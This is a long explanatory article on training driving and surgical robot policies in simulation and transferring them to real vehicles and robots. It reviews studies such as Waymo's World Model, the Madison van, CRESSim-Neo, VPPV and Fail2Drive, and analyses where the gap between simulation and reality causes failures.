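Adding thirty minutes of human driving data to training cut at-fault collisions by about two thirds. It also more than doubled the rate of leaving the road, so the share of trips completed safely hardly changed. Hitting another road user is usually worse than leaving the road, so this may still be an improvement, but a smaller one than the collision rate alone suggests. The replayed humans couldn't react to the policy either, so the test shows that the policy fits around the paths people took, but not whether people would find its driving predictable. Like the Apple study, it did not involve a real car.

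### What a count of miles leaves out

Developers often report how many miles they have simulated. In February 2026 Waymo put its total in the billions. In August it wrote of "tens of billions" but did not make clear whether this was a total or a weekly figure. Waymo did not break down either figure by what the software was doing during those miles.

A large number of simulated miles can mean little, as Apple's self-play training shows. It covered 1.6 billion km, or about a billion miles, which is five times the 200 million miles Waymo's cars have driven on real roads without a human driver. The training run took less than ten days on one machine and cost less than $8,000, at the researchers' price of under $5 per million km. All of the driving took place on variations of the same 136 km of lanes, and the training used no camera images.

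The policy also learned very little from most of those miles. As training went on, ordinary straight-line driving came to make up most of the data, and the network could already predict its outcome. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discarded up to 80% of the samples, keeping those in which an action had turned out noticeably better or worse than expected. This sped up learning without increasing the amount of experience the policy needed.

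To interpret a count of simulated miles, a reader needs to know which situations came up and how often. A thousand miles of empty motorway, for example, give a car fewer chances to hit a pedestrian than a hundred metres past a school. The reader also needs to know how the other road users behaved, whether the software had to work from sensor data, whether the miles were for training or testing, and which version of the software drove them.

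### From CARLA to a van in Madison

A few research teams have put a policy that learned to drive in simulation into a real vehicle. In 2018 the British company Wayve did this with a lane-following policy on a rural road, using image translation. The van in Madison, Wisconsin, is a more recent example with a more complicated task.

Huang and colleagues divide their system, Sim2Real-AD, into four components. Three are the simplified map (the Geometric Observation Bridge), the vehicle-independent commands (Physics-Aware Action Mapping) and the two-stage training (Two-Phase Progressive Training). The fourth, the Real-time Deployment Pipeline, connects everything to the van and adds a safety layer that the policy can't override.

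The policy learned in one simulated town among 20 cars, 20 motorcycles, 20 bicycles and 20 pedestrians. The motorcycles followed closely and often cut in. The vision-language model that helped to compute the reward did not help control the van. At 20 decisions a second, the van had 50 milliseconds for each decision. The trained policy and its map-making software together took 27 milliseconds. When the researchers timed a vision-language model of this kind on the van's computer, it took about 580 milliseconds per decision.

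The vehicle was an electric Ford E-Transit with three lidar units, seven cameras and a radar, but the policy used only one forward-facing camera. It followed 47 GPS points that someone had recorded by driving the route by hand. The safety layer enforced the 15 km/h limit and applied the emergency brake if, for example, the camera feed stopped or the van left a permitted area. A safety driver could take over at any time.

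Each of the three scenarios had 20 trials. In the first, the van followed a car that kept changing speed. In the second, it had to get around a stationary obstacle, such as a parked vehicle with traffic cones. In the third, it came to a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian near the crossing. A trial counted as a success only if the van finished the task in reasonable time without human help. The main policy succeeded in 90%, 80% and 75% of trials, in that order.

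The safety driver had to intervene in four of the 20 stop-sign trials, and in 16 with the comparison policy, which had a simpler reward. Both policies used the same software to get from camera to steering, so this large difference probably comes from what they learned in simulation. The absolute rates are much less certain. With 15 successes in 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 51% to 91%.

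The road results look better than the simulated ones because the road tests were easier. In simulation, the same policy completed 8 of 30 runs through dense traffic. Of the other 22, 9 ended in a collision and 13 ended because the car ran a red light. None of the three road scenarios involved a traffic light, so the most common failure in simulation could not occur there. The simulated tests also give only weak evidence for the method. A policy that received the camera-based maps with no adaptation completed 6 of 30 runs, only two fewer than the full system.

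The 15 km/h speed cap may also have helped. Before the drives, the researchers fed the policy recorded frames from the van's camera. On frames where their software detected a hazard at the stop sign, the speed the policy output fell by only 2.4 km/h, to 30 km/h. Huang and colleagues treat this as a check that the policy reacts at all, since isolated recorded frames don't represent driving well. The van's actual speeds on the road were far lower, which the researchers attribute to the cap and the pace of the vehicle ahead.

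### The Waymo World Model

The commercial robotaxi operator Waymo announced its World Model in February 2026. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo argues that this training lets the company simulate events its own cars have never recorded, while most companies in the industry train their simulators only on driving data they collected themselves.

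Ordinary videos contain no lidar data, so Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar output in the format of its own sensors. When the model simulates an elephant, it can base the image on videos of elephants, but unless a Waymo car has scanned an elephant, it must extrapolate the lidar returns from Waymo's recordings of other things.

Engineers can use driving inputs to change what the car did in a recorded scene, for instance to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead when it gave way. They can edit the layout to move other road users, alter the road or change the traffic lights. They can also use written prompts to change the weather or time of day, or to create a whole scene. The model can also turn a dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's cameras and lidar would have recorded there. Waymo considers this the model's most realistic mode because it starts from real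 footage, but the model still has to fill in whatever the dashcam didn't record, such as most of the view to the sides and rear.

Long scenes are harder to simulate because they take more computing and their quality tends to deteriorate as the simulation runs. Waymo uses a more efficient version of the model for these scenes and says it keeps realism high.

Little public evidence is available to check these claims. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Waymo says internal benchmarks show the highest level of realism to date, but it has not shared a figure.

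Waabi, a rival developer, does give a figure for its simulator, Waabi World. Its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, told Axios that the simulator had achieved a "realism score" of 99.7%, based on how closely a vehicle's driving in simulation matches its driving in the real world, rather than on how convincing the images look. Waabi measured this with its own method of paired tests. The score's implications for safety depend on which situations Waabi paired, since nobody can safely stage the most dangerous ones on a real road.

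### How commercial systems use real and simulated driving

Commercial robotaxi software, unlike the van's policy, did not learn to drive wholly in simulation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers. It now has far more recordings from cars driving themselves, and uses those too.

Waymo describes two training loops. In the inner loop, the driving software practises in simulation by reinforcement learning. A separate network called the Critic evaluates how well it drives, and the software receives rewards or penalties. The outer loop begins with recordings from real roads, which the Critic searches for poor driving. Waymo generates better alternatives for the software to learn from, tests the changes in simulation, and puts the new version through a safety review before releasing it.

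Developers first train large versions of these networks, then train smaller ones to reproduce the large networks' behaviour. The small networks are fast enough to drive a car or to run huge numbers of simulations. This is also called teacher-student training, but here the teacher's advantage is its size rather than access to the simulator's exact state.

The driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one model, the Waymo Foundation Model. Sharing it saves work and lets an improvement reach all three, but it could also give them the same errors. If the shared model is wrong about how cyclists behave in heavy rain, the simulator may generate the wrong behaviour, the driving software may learn from it, and the Critic may fail to flag it. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, raised a similar worry with Axios about synthetic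 training data in general: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, was harsher about developers who use simulated data both to build and to validate world models.

Waymo responds that it also has real driving, and it cites its crash record. Through the outer loop, the company can discover errors that all three networks share, but only if the cars encounter a situation that exposes the error and someone or something notices it. Waymo says nothing replaces miles driven with no human in the car, because they reveal situations that simulations "might unconsciously smooth over".

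In its two accounts of how it trains its software, Waymo doesn't report how much the software learned from real recordings and how much from reinforcement learning in simulation, how many distinct scenes the simulated miles contained, or how the company checks that its simulated road users behave like real ones. The World Model announcement doesn't give the share of training or testing that uses generated scenes. Without this information, an outsider can't work out how much of the cars' performance on the road is due to simulation.

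## How are surgical robots trained on simulated tasks?

A surgical robot has to touch mostly soft things to do its job, so its developers need a program that computes how tissue moves when an instrument pulls, cuts or stitches it. A driving simulator can treat nearly everything on the road as a solid object, because a car that touches something has usually already failed.

### Why tissue is hard to simulate

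Most soft tissue stretches easily at first and then stiffens. If an instrument pulls too hard, the tissue tears, and the simulator has to represent a new shape with new edges. A cut blood vessel adds fluid to the scene, which can block the camera's view. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Surgical Robotic Exposure Task on Deformable Tissues*, identify irregular shape, non-linear mechanics and a poor view of the target as obstacles for a robot that has to pull tissue aside by itself.

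Tissue stiffness also differs between patients, and scarring or inflammation may make one part of an organ much stiffer than another. Engineers can calibrate a robot arm in advance, but they can't pull on a patient's liver before surgery to measure its stiffness. Developers can randomise the stiffness in simulation, but they still need measurements of real tissue to choose the range.

A full surgical scene contains metal instruments, soft organs, thread and blood, which all affect one another. *CRESSim-Neo* (Ou, Naheen and colleagues, 2026) adds that a surgical simulator may also have to support suction, cutting, and burning tissue to stop bleeding. General robotics simulators rarely include these, and adding one to an existing program takes a lot of engineering.

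### Three ways to compute soft tissue

The **finite-element method** divides the tissue into small blocks, usually tetrahedra. A material law gives the force with which each block resists stretching or squashing. The program then solves an equation of motion for the corners of all the blocks,

$$M\ddot{x} + D\dot{x} + f(x) = f_{\text{ext}},$$

where $x$ holds the positions of the corners, $M$ their masses, $D$ the damping, $f(x)$ the elastic forces inside the tissue, and $f_{\text{ext}}$ the outside forces, such as gravity and the pull of an instrument. The constants in the material law are properties that a laboratory can measure.

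**Position-based dynamics** replaces most of the forces with rules about positions. At each step, the program does the following:

1. Predict where each particle of tissue would go if nothing held it back.
2. Find the rules that this prediction breaks, such as a fixed distance between neighbouring particles or a fixed volume.
3. Move the particles directly to reduce the violations, and repeat this several times.
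4. Work out the new speeds from the change in position.

The simulated stiffness can depend on how many times the program repeats the correction. Suppose an instrument has pulled two particles 2 mm too far apart, and each pass removes a tenth of the remaining error. Ten passes leave an error of about 0.7 mm and twenty leave about 0.24 mm, so more passes make the tissue stiffer even with the same tissue properties. A later version of the method, XPBD, largely removes this dependence by giving each rule an explicit softness. CRESSim-Neo uses XPBD where needed.

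The **material point method** also represents tissue as particles but computes the forces on a background grid. In each step, the program transfers the particles' mass and velocity to the grid, solves for the motion there, and uses the result to update the particles. Because no mesh connects the particles, the method handles tearing and very large deformations well.

| Method | Accuracy | Speed | Stability |
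|---|---|---|---|
| Finite elements | High, if the material law is right and the blocks are small enough | Slow | Needs short time steps or a costly solver, and can fail when a block is crushed flat |
| Position-based dynamics | Plausible movement, but a looser link to measured tissue properties | Fast | Very stable, even with long time steps |
| Material point method | Good for tearing and large deformations, with detail limited by the grid | Slow | Has no mesh to tangle, but usually needs short time steps |

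Ou and colleagues chose position-based dynamics because they think the other two methods are often too slow for robotics. Their benchmarks measure speed, not how closely the simulated tissue behaves like real tissue. A stable simulation can look convincing even when its forces are wrong.

Soft bodies are slow to simulate even with the fast method. On one graphics card, CRESSim-Neo ran a rigid task, balancing a pole on a cart, at 2.03 million steps a second across 8,192 simultaneous copies. A task of pushing a soft object reached about 8,860 steps a second, and running more than about 512 copies did not make it faster. At those rates, ten million steps would take about five seconds with the pole and 19 minutes with the soft object, not counting learning time.

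### What current simulators can represent

SurRoL, an open-source simulator from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), provides simulated da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK) arms for reinforcement learning. *SurRoL* (2021) describes tasks for one instrument, two instruments and the camera arm. An early version of its code repository, med-air's *SurRoL*, lists ten tasks and uses PyBullet, a general physics engine best suited to rigid objects. The group later added a hand controller that lets people demonstrate tasks in the simulator, and published separate work on soft bodies in 2024.

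ORBIT-Surgical runs on NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. According to The Decoder's *ORBIT-Surgical uses Nvidia's physics simulation and ray tracing to train surgical robots*, its developers transferred trained policies to a real dVRK with a success rate of only 50%, which they attributed partly to stretching effects that the simulator left out. Ou and colleagues argue that the physics engine behind Isaac Sim has only limited support for soft bodies, so surgical simulators that rely on it often give up some physical realism or surgical relevance. They are promoting an alternative, but soft-tissue cutting was still a planned feature when ORBIT-Surgical was released, which is consistent with their criticism.

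| Simulator | Physics | What it represents | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurRoL | PyBullet in the original version | dVRK instruments, camera control and training exercises | Little soft tissue in the original version |
| ORBIT-Surgical | Isaac Sim | Instruments and rigid objects, with some soft bodies | No cutting of soft tissue at release |
| LapGym | Finite elements, through the open-source program SOFA | Deformable tissue in keyhole surgery | Slow for large-scale learning |
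| CRESSim-Neo | Position-based dynamics | Soft tissue, blood, thread, stitching, suction, heat damage and ultrasound images | Less accurate contact between rigid objects |

A simulator may model an operation only in simplified form. In CRESSim-Neo's tissue-retraction task, the program attaches the tissue to the instrument at the chosen point, so a policy trained on this task gets no practice with tissue that slips out of the gripper. In the suction task, the program pulls nearby blood particles towards the tool and deletes those that reach it. Ou and colleagues warn that the weakness with rigid contact can affect the grasping of rigid objects. This may matter in surgery too, because surgical needles are rigid.

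### VPPV, from SurRoL to a live animal

VPPV is the CUHK system behind the live-animal test mentioned earlier. Yonghao Long, Qi Dou and colleagues published it in *Science Robotics* in 2025. The name stands for its components: visual parsing, perceptual regressor, policy learning and visual servoing. CUHK's *Embodied Intelligence Platform for Surgical Robot Automation* describes the design as a combination of learning from data and classical control. The components work in sequence:

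1. **Visual parsing** turns the endoscope's picture into something simpler. Large, general-purpose vision networks pick out the contents of the scene and estimate how far away they are.
2. The **perceptual regressor**, a smaller network, converts the parsed picture into a few physically meaningful quantities, such as positions.
3. The **policy** uses these quantities to decide how the instrument should move.
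4. **Visual servoing**, a conventional control method, uses the live picture to correct the instrument's movement as it approaches its goal.

According to the current version of med-air's *SurRoL* code repository, the researchers first generated data in SurRoL and trained the regressor on it. They then placed the regressor in the simulator and trained the policy with reinforcement learning. The policy therefore learned from the regressor's estimates, including their errors, much as the van's policy in Madison learned from imperfect maps.

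The other two components, existing vision networks and a servoing controller that follows programmed rules, were not trained in SurRoL. The researchers also had to calibrate the stereo endoscope and its position relative to the robot arms. CUHK's *The surgeon's third hand* (2025) describes the transfer to the real robot as zero-shot.

Like other forms of input abstraction, this design makes the simulator's appearance less important but makes the policy depend more on the vision networks. If they misjudge the depth of a wet, shiny surface, a policy that works correctly will still move the arm towards the wrong place. Visual servoing can correct some errors in the arm's movement, but only if the system has identified the right target.

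The researchers tested VPPV on the bench, *ex vivo* and *in vivo*. In the bench tests, a dVRK performed the kind of game-like exercises that trainee surgeons practise. The researchers used another robot, the Sentire surgical system, for the *ex vivo* and *in vivo* tests. CUHK reports stable performance in the live animal despite changes in lighting and tissue appearance.

CUHK's announcements give no trial counts or success rates for any of the three settings. They show that the robot completed the retraction, gauze and clipping tasks in a living body, but not how often it failed or a surgeon had to step in. Commercial interests also influenced how the test was presented. MedTech Spectrum's *Cornerstone Robotics completes world's first clinical validation of autonomous surgery* calls it a clinical validation on Cornerstone's own Sentire system, although the test involved an animal and no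 patients. CUHK more accurately calls the setting pre-clinical.

Later work on the same framework used real training data again. *SurgAM* (2026) keeps a visual servoing controller based on VPPV and adds a network that marks where in the image the robot should act. The researchers fine-tuned a version of the network for each phantom, using demonstrations by a person who controlled the robot remotely. They write that complete surgical autonomy still requires validation beyond controlled phantoms.

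### Learning tissue retraction from images

A policy can also work directly from camera images, which avoids describing a deforming sheet of tissue in a few numbers. Scheikl, Tagliabue and colleagues (2024) tested this on a dVRK in *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Visual Reinforcement Learning of Deformable Object Manipulation*, using work from 2022. The robot had to grasp a silicone sheet that stood in for tissue and pull it back to reveal a red marker.

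The researchers built the same scene in SOFA with finite elements and trained the policy for ten million steps. They used image translation to close the visual gap between simulation and reality. They trained the translator on about 279,000 real and 109,000 simulated images, which did not need to be paired. The real images came from 246 retractions and took 2.6 hours to record.

The researchers checked 600 translated images by hand for invented or distorted features. CycleGAN, a widely used method, produced visible faults in 60% of them, while the method they chose did so in 6.5%. They also trained seven copies of the chosen translator and switched between them at random during training. In early tests, this worked much better than using a single copy.

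In simulation, the policy succeeded every time. The researchers then ran it on the real robot from 32 starting positions, along with a second policy trained on untranslated simulated images. In some runs, the policy controlled the real robot but received images from the simulator, which copied the real gripper's position.

| Images used in training | Images received on the real robot | Successes |
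|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Simulated | 32 of 32 |
| Translated | Simulated, then translated | 25 of 32 |
| Translated | Real | 16 of 32 |
| Translated | Real, then passed through the translator | 13 of 32 |

With real images, the policy succeeded in 16 of 32 runs, which is the 50% success rate that the study reports for its intended use. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 32% to 68%. The comparison between the rows is more useful. All 32 runs succeeded when the policy trained and ran on plain simulated images, so the difference between the simulated and real arm did not by itself prevent success. Training on translated images reduced the number of successes to 25 even before real images were used, and switching to real images reduced it to 16. Scheikl and colleagues suggest that translation discards information and makes the scene harder for the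 policy to interpret.

The perfect score is weaker evidence that the simulated tissue was realistic. The grasping point and the end point never changed. The simulator grasped the sheet automatically once the gripper was close enough, and it counted a retraction as complete when the gripper came within 3 mm of the end point. A policy could therefore succeed by steering the gripper to two fixed places, whether or not the sheet stretched realistically.

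The method depends on a precisely placed camera, because the translator learns to change the appearance of a scene but not the viewpoint. This is a limitation in surgery, where the endoscope moves during an operation. Even in simulation, some camera positions that looked almost the same to the researchers made the task impossible to learn.

### Correcting the robot's joint readings

The dVRK moves its instruments with cables, which stretch and rub, so the measured joint angles differ from the true ones. An error of 0.05 radians (about 3°) in one joint shifts a point 10 cm away by 5 mm, enough to miss a small vessel.

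In *Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) used teacher-student training in ORBIT-Surgical to produce a policy that corrects kinematic errors using camera images of the instrument. The teacher was trained by reinforcement learning to follow a given path and received the exact joint angles. The student received joint angles with a random error of up to 0.05 radians each, along with the image positions of five points on the instrument.

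The student controlled the simulated arm while it learned, so it also practised recovering from its own mistakes. In simulation, its position error was about 1.2 mm, compared with 0.6 mm for the teacher. Training took about 60 hours on one graphics card.

The real dVRK had to place a peg on a vertical stick by following a path that a person had demonstrated. The researchers compared the policy with replaying the demonstrated path using the robot's own geometry. When the task stayed within 2 cm of its original location, replay succeeded in all 60 attempts and the policy in 54. When they moved the task 4 cm or more, replay failed in all 60 attempts and the policy succeeded in 41.

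Replay worked near the original location because the demonstrator had compensated for the arm's errors there, and the recording preserved those corrections. The errors were different elsewhere, so the learned policy did far better than replay there, though slightly worse near the original location.

The correction depends entirely on the camera. The policy succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts with all five points visible, 3 with two hidden, and none with four hidden. An operator also had to mark the points by hand at the start of each run. In surgery, blood or tissue could easily cover some of them, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their tracking works poorly when points are covered or the lighting changes.

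### Generating synthetic demonstrations

Large collections of surgical video exist, but most of the footage doesn't record how the instruments' joints and grippers moved, so a policy has no actions to imitate. In *Cosmos-H-Surgical*, He, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this by generating new videos and then estimating the missing actions.

The researchers started with a general video model from NVIDIA and trained it on 2,447 clips of surgery, each with a detailed written description. The clips showed four actions: grasping a needle, pushing it through tissue, pulling the thread and tying a knot. The resulting world model takes a starting image and a written instruction, and generates a video of what follows. It does not take the robot's actions as input, so a policy can't practise in it by trial and error. *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (2026) describes a related simulator that accepts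 the movements of both arms.

To recover the actions, He and colleagues used an **inverse dynamics model**, which estimates the actions that led from one state to another. Given two video frames, 16 frames apart, the model estimated the position, rotation and opening of both instruments for the frames in between. They trained it on real recordings with known actions, then used it to label the generated videos.

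The test task was to pick up a needle from a rubber pad with one arm and hand it to the other. The researchers trained each policy on 5, 10 or 20 real demonstrations, either alone or after training it on 56 or 560 synthetic ones. They trained the world model and the inverse dynamics model on the same small sets of real demonstrations. They also trained the inverse dynamics model on 66 recordings of other movements by the same robot, so the result with five demonstrations depended on more real data than those five.

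He and colleagues report that policies trained with synthetic data outperformed the others "on a real surgical robot platform". They measured how closely each policy's outputs matched the recorded actions in 40 further demonstrations. Adding synthetic data reduced the average error, and adding more reduced it further. The pattern held with longer training and with a different policy network. But the policies did not control the robot in this test, so the study doesn't show how much more often the robot would complete the hand-over.

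A smaller average error does not necessarily mean more successful hand-overs. A demonstration lasts about 217 frames, and the gripper closes on the needle in only a few of them. An error of a few millimetres at that moment could make the robot miss while hardly changing the average. The study's 73.2% success rate is based on experts' judgements of whether the needle hand-over looked complete in generated videos, not on a robot's performance. The rate was 51.8% without the surgical clips, so the clips helped the model generate the task.

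The estimated actions also contain errors. A video can show a needle handover that the real instruments couldn't reproduce, and the inverse dynamics model will still assign actions to it. The researchers try to limit the effect of these errors by training on the synthetic demonstrations first and the real ones last.

### What simulation adds to real demonstrations

Some of the most advanced surgical policies were trained without a simulator. Medical Device Developments' *Autonomous surgical robot reaches new milestone in gallbladder procedures* reports that SRT-H, the system that automated steps of gallbladder removal on tissue outside the body, learned from videos of surgeons operating on pig cadavers. Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) used imitation learning to teach a robot to grasp and pull back bowel where a surgeon points. They ran the policy on a phantom, on pig bowel outside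 the body and in a live pig.

Demonstrations on real tissue record how the tissue responds when a surgeon pulls on it, including effects that no programmer thought to simulate. Better graphics can't supply this information. But each demonstration takes a surgeon's time and requires a robot that records its own movements.

Yan and colleagues compared their simulation-trained policy with ACT, a standard imitation policy, which they trained on 80 real demonstrations of the peg task. With the camera in its original position, each policy succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts. When the researchers shifted or turned the camera, the simulation-trained policy succeeded in 52 of 80 attempts and ACT in 35. In this case, simulation training did not improve the success rate with the original camera position, but it made the policy less sensitive to camera changes.

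The policy still succeeded in only 8 of 20 attempts when the camera was rotated by 10°, although training had included rotations of up to 10°. The comparison with ACT also somewhat favours the policy, because it received a demonstrated path to follow, while ACT had to work out the movement from images. Simulation did not replace the human demonstrations, because the same recordings supplied the paths.

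Surgical robots can also learn more efficiently in simulation when people first show them what to do. *Human-in-the-loop Embodied Intelligence with Interactive Simulation Environment for Surgical Robot Learning* (2023) combines human demonstrations given in SurRoL with reinforcement learning, and reports promising gains in learning efficiency. With demonstrations, the policy doesn't have to discover the whole task by chance, and it can then use the simulator to try variations that nobody demonstrated.

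Recovery from mistakes is probably the most useful thing to practise in simulation, because surgeons' demonstrations mostly show procedures going well. A simulated policy can learn from thousands of errors, as Yan's student policy and the retractor arm did. But both tasks involved rigid objects, and the simulators did not have to compute damage to tissue.

To teach a robot to recover from a slipping grip on a bleeding vessel, a simulator would have to model the tissue, the blood and the contact with the instrument accurately enough for the recovery to work in a body. CRESSim-Neo combines several of these elements, but Ou and colleagues leave transfer to a real robot outside the scope of their work. Where developers already have good demonstrations on real tissue, the case for adding simulated practice is therefore strongest for changes in viewpoint, starting position and instrument error,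 and weakest for tissue injuries.

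## Where does transfer fail, and why?

Researchers can locate a transfer failure by running the same policy in simulation and on the real machine, then removing one part of its design at a time. If removing a part makes little difference in simulation but ruins performance on the real machine, that part was probably making up for something the simulator lacks. Wang and colleagues tested their retractor policy this way.

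### The retractor policy, part by part

To take over the retractor, the robot has to grip the exposed part of the shaft without bumping it or the surgeon's hand, and keep the tissue in place when the surgeon lets go. The researchers photographed each of the 50 retractor positions from two angles so that a surgeon could recreate it for each policy. The robot had one attempt per position.

The researchers trained the full policy on 1,500 simulated episodes. They also trained seven other versions, each missing one element of the design, and tested every version 50 times in simulation and 50 times on the phantom.

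| What the version lacked | Grasped in simulation | Grasped on the phantom | Retraction preserved on the phantom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full policy) | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| Practice with inputs blanked out near the grasp | 96% | 88% | 68% |
| Recovery demonstrations | 80% | 78% | 34% |
| Half of the grasp positions | 82% | 58% | 18% |
| The angle of the retractor's flat face | 84% | 76% | 58% |
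| The blacked-out background | 88% | 22% | 12% |
| A smooth approach with limited joint movements | 86% | 54% | 42% |
| The straight final entry | 84% | 68% | 36% |

Grasp rates ranged from 80% to 96% in simulation and from 22% to 90% on the real arm. Removing the mask that blacked out the background lowered the grasp rate by 6 percentage points in simulation (three runs out of 50) and by 68 points on the real arm. The simulated scene contained a hand and some tissue-coloured shapes, but no draped abdomen, surgeon or operating room. The policy therefore saw the same sparse surroundings in the simulated test as in training, but not in the real test. In 29 of the unmasked policy's 39 real misses, the arm hit the retractor or the surgeon's hand before it could grasp. The experiment did not include an unmasked policy trained on widely varied backgrounds, so it doesn't show whether domain randomisation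 would have worked as well as masking.

How the arm moved also mattered more in reality than in simulation. The policy issues two seconds of movement at a time and gets no new picture until the arm has carried it out, so it can't correct the real arm's drift during the movement. Removing the smooth approach lowered performance by 8 points in simulation and 36 on the phantom, where the gripper often ended up beside the shaft. Removing the straight entry lowered it by 10 points in simulation and 22 on the phantom, and 14 of the 16 misses on the phantom were early collisions.

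The full policy grasped the retractor 45 times but lost the retraction in six of those grasps. If the gripper closes off-centre, its pads can push or twist the shaft and let the tissue move. The simulator did not model deformable tissue mechanics, so it could not predict whether the tissue would stay in place. Its closest measure was how far the retractor's tip moved after the simulated surgeon let go, which predicted real retraction poorly. The version without the angle of the flat face moved the tip furthest, by 20 mm on average, but preserved retraction on the phantom more often than five of the other versions. The version without the straight entry moved the tip by only 10 mm on average but preserved retraction in just 36% of real trials.

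Simulation did correctly show that one alternative network, ACT, was much weaker than the main policy. The researchers trained ACT and another network, SmolVLA, with the same inputs and demonstrations. ACT grasped the retractor in 52% of simulated trials and 48% of real ones, and SmolVLA in 80% and 74%. But simulation was misleading about the parts of the design that dealt with differences between the simulator and the real robot.

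### Small cars on matching tracks

Full-size cars are expensive to crash, so researchers have run most paired tests of this kind with model cars. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a 1:16 scale car on an 11-metre indoor track with a detailed virtual copy of both. They trained each of three lane-keeping networks once on virtual images and once on real ones. The simulated and real cars therefore ran the same network designs with different trained policies, so some of the differences between the cars may come from training.

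In normal driving, the steering commands had much the same distribution in simulation and reality, but the cars' positions in the lane differed. Comparing the commands alone would have suggested that the behaviour transferred. The researchers then digitally added disturbances such as blur, noise and fog to the camera images while the cars drove. The result was equally severe in both settings for 58% of the 285 combinations of network and disturbance, worse in reality for 27%, and worse in simulation for 15%.

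The pattern was reversed for adversarial images, which contain a small, calculated change meant to make the network steer the wrong way. The simulated cars completed 4 of 36 runs with these images without leaving the road, while the real cars completed 14. The researchers suggest that the simulator's clean, predictable images are easier to attack, while real-world noise disrupts the attack.

A later study, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025), tested the same two trained systems on a small car in simulation, in reality and in two intermediate settings. One system was a network trained on real driving to steer directly from camera images. The other had separate parts for detecting obstacles with a depth sensor, planning a path and following it. In the first intermediate setting, called vehicle-in-the-loop,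 the real car moves but receives simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, it receives real sensor data with virtual objects added.

Both systems completed an easy obstacle course every time in all four settings. The table shows how many runs failed on a harder course and in a room that was not in the camera network's training data.

| System and course | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Reality |
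|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, harder course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, harder course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | No test | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | No test | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator made the same camera network look worse than it was on one course, where it produced failures that the real car did not have, and better than it was on another, where it missed real failures. A developer therefore can't correct for the gap between simulation and reality by assuming that simulated results are always somewhat too optimistic.

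The intermediate tests help locate the cause of these failures. Given the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one, and it turned left much more tightly. Putting the real car in the loop removed nearly all of that difference, but the camera network still failed every run on the harder course. It stopped failing only when it received real images. For the depth-sensor system, the researchers bypassed obstacle detection and gave the planner the exact obstacle positions. The system then completed all eight runs in both settings, so its four real-world failures had come from perception.

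The small car, simple tracks and few runs limit the evidence. If simulation and reality had the same failure rate, a split as uneven as 0 of 8 against 4 of 8 would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The mixed-reality results make the finding more convincing because they reproduced the number of real failures in every row. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems with full-size cars and commercial simulators, though not necessarily to the same degree.

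### When repeated simulations disagree

The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that repeated runs of the same simulated test can end differently. Software engineers call such tests flaky. This variation complicates these comparisons, although Aljalbout and colleagues list repeatability among the advantages of simulation. One common cause of the variation is timing. If the simulator and the driving software run as separate programs, a busy computer may deliver a camera frame slightly late, so the car brakes slightly late.

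The survey treats flakiness, where the same test gives different results on different runs, as a complication in measuring the reality gap rather than as part of the gap. Suppose a simulated test ends in a crash in 10% of its runs. A developer who runs it once has a 90% chance of seeing no crash, and would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the real car then crashes in the same situation, the developer may blame the simulator for missing a failure that it could have shown on another run.

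Real tests also vary. Stocco and colleagues ran each combination of network and disturbance once per setting, so variation between runs may explain some of the disagreements they found. Fixing the simulator's random numbers and making it wait for the driving software can make a test repeatable, but the test then produces only one of the possible outcomes. A developer who wants a failure rate still has to vary the starting conditions and run the test many times.

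### Failures without a reality gap

A policy can also fail, even in simulation, because it never learned the task in a general form. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested this in CARLA with 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair used a standard CARLA scenario, and the other kept the same road and traffic but changed one thing, such as adding an unfamiliar obstacle or replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The physics and rendering engine stayed the same, so a reality gap could not explain a difference in the results.

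All seven learned driving systems did worse on the changed routes than on the familiar ones, and their success rates fell by an average of 22.8%. PlanT 2.0 had the highest success rate of the seven on familiar routes, but its rate fell from 85% to 58% on the changed ones. The researchers also wrote a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's internal state, and it completed 95% of the changed routes. They had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios, so its result shows that the routes were drivable, but not that rule-based drivers generalise better.

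Some failures suggest that the systems had learned to recognise particular CARLA objects instead of working out where the road was clear. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so it does not have to detect them. It handled standard roadworks perfectly, but never succeeded when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar, depended on the sign instead and never succeeded without it. In another scenario, a wall blocked the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. None of the four systems that the researchers examined in detail got through any of these runs, although one had lidar, which can detect a wall whatever is printed on it.

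The four systems' combined measure of driving quality and success fell by about 7% when they only had to slow down or stop for something that looked unusual. It fell by about 54% when they had to do something unfamiliar, such as wait at a completely blocked road or follow people walking in the lane.

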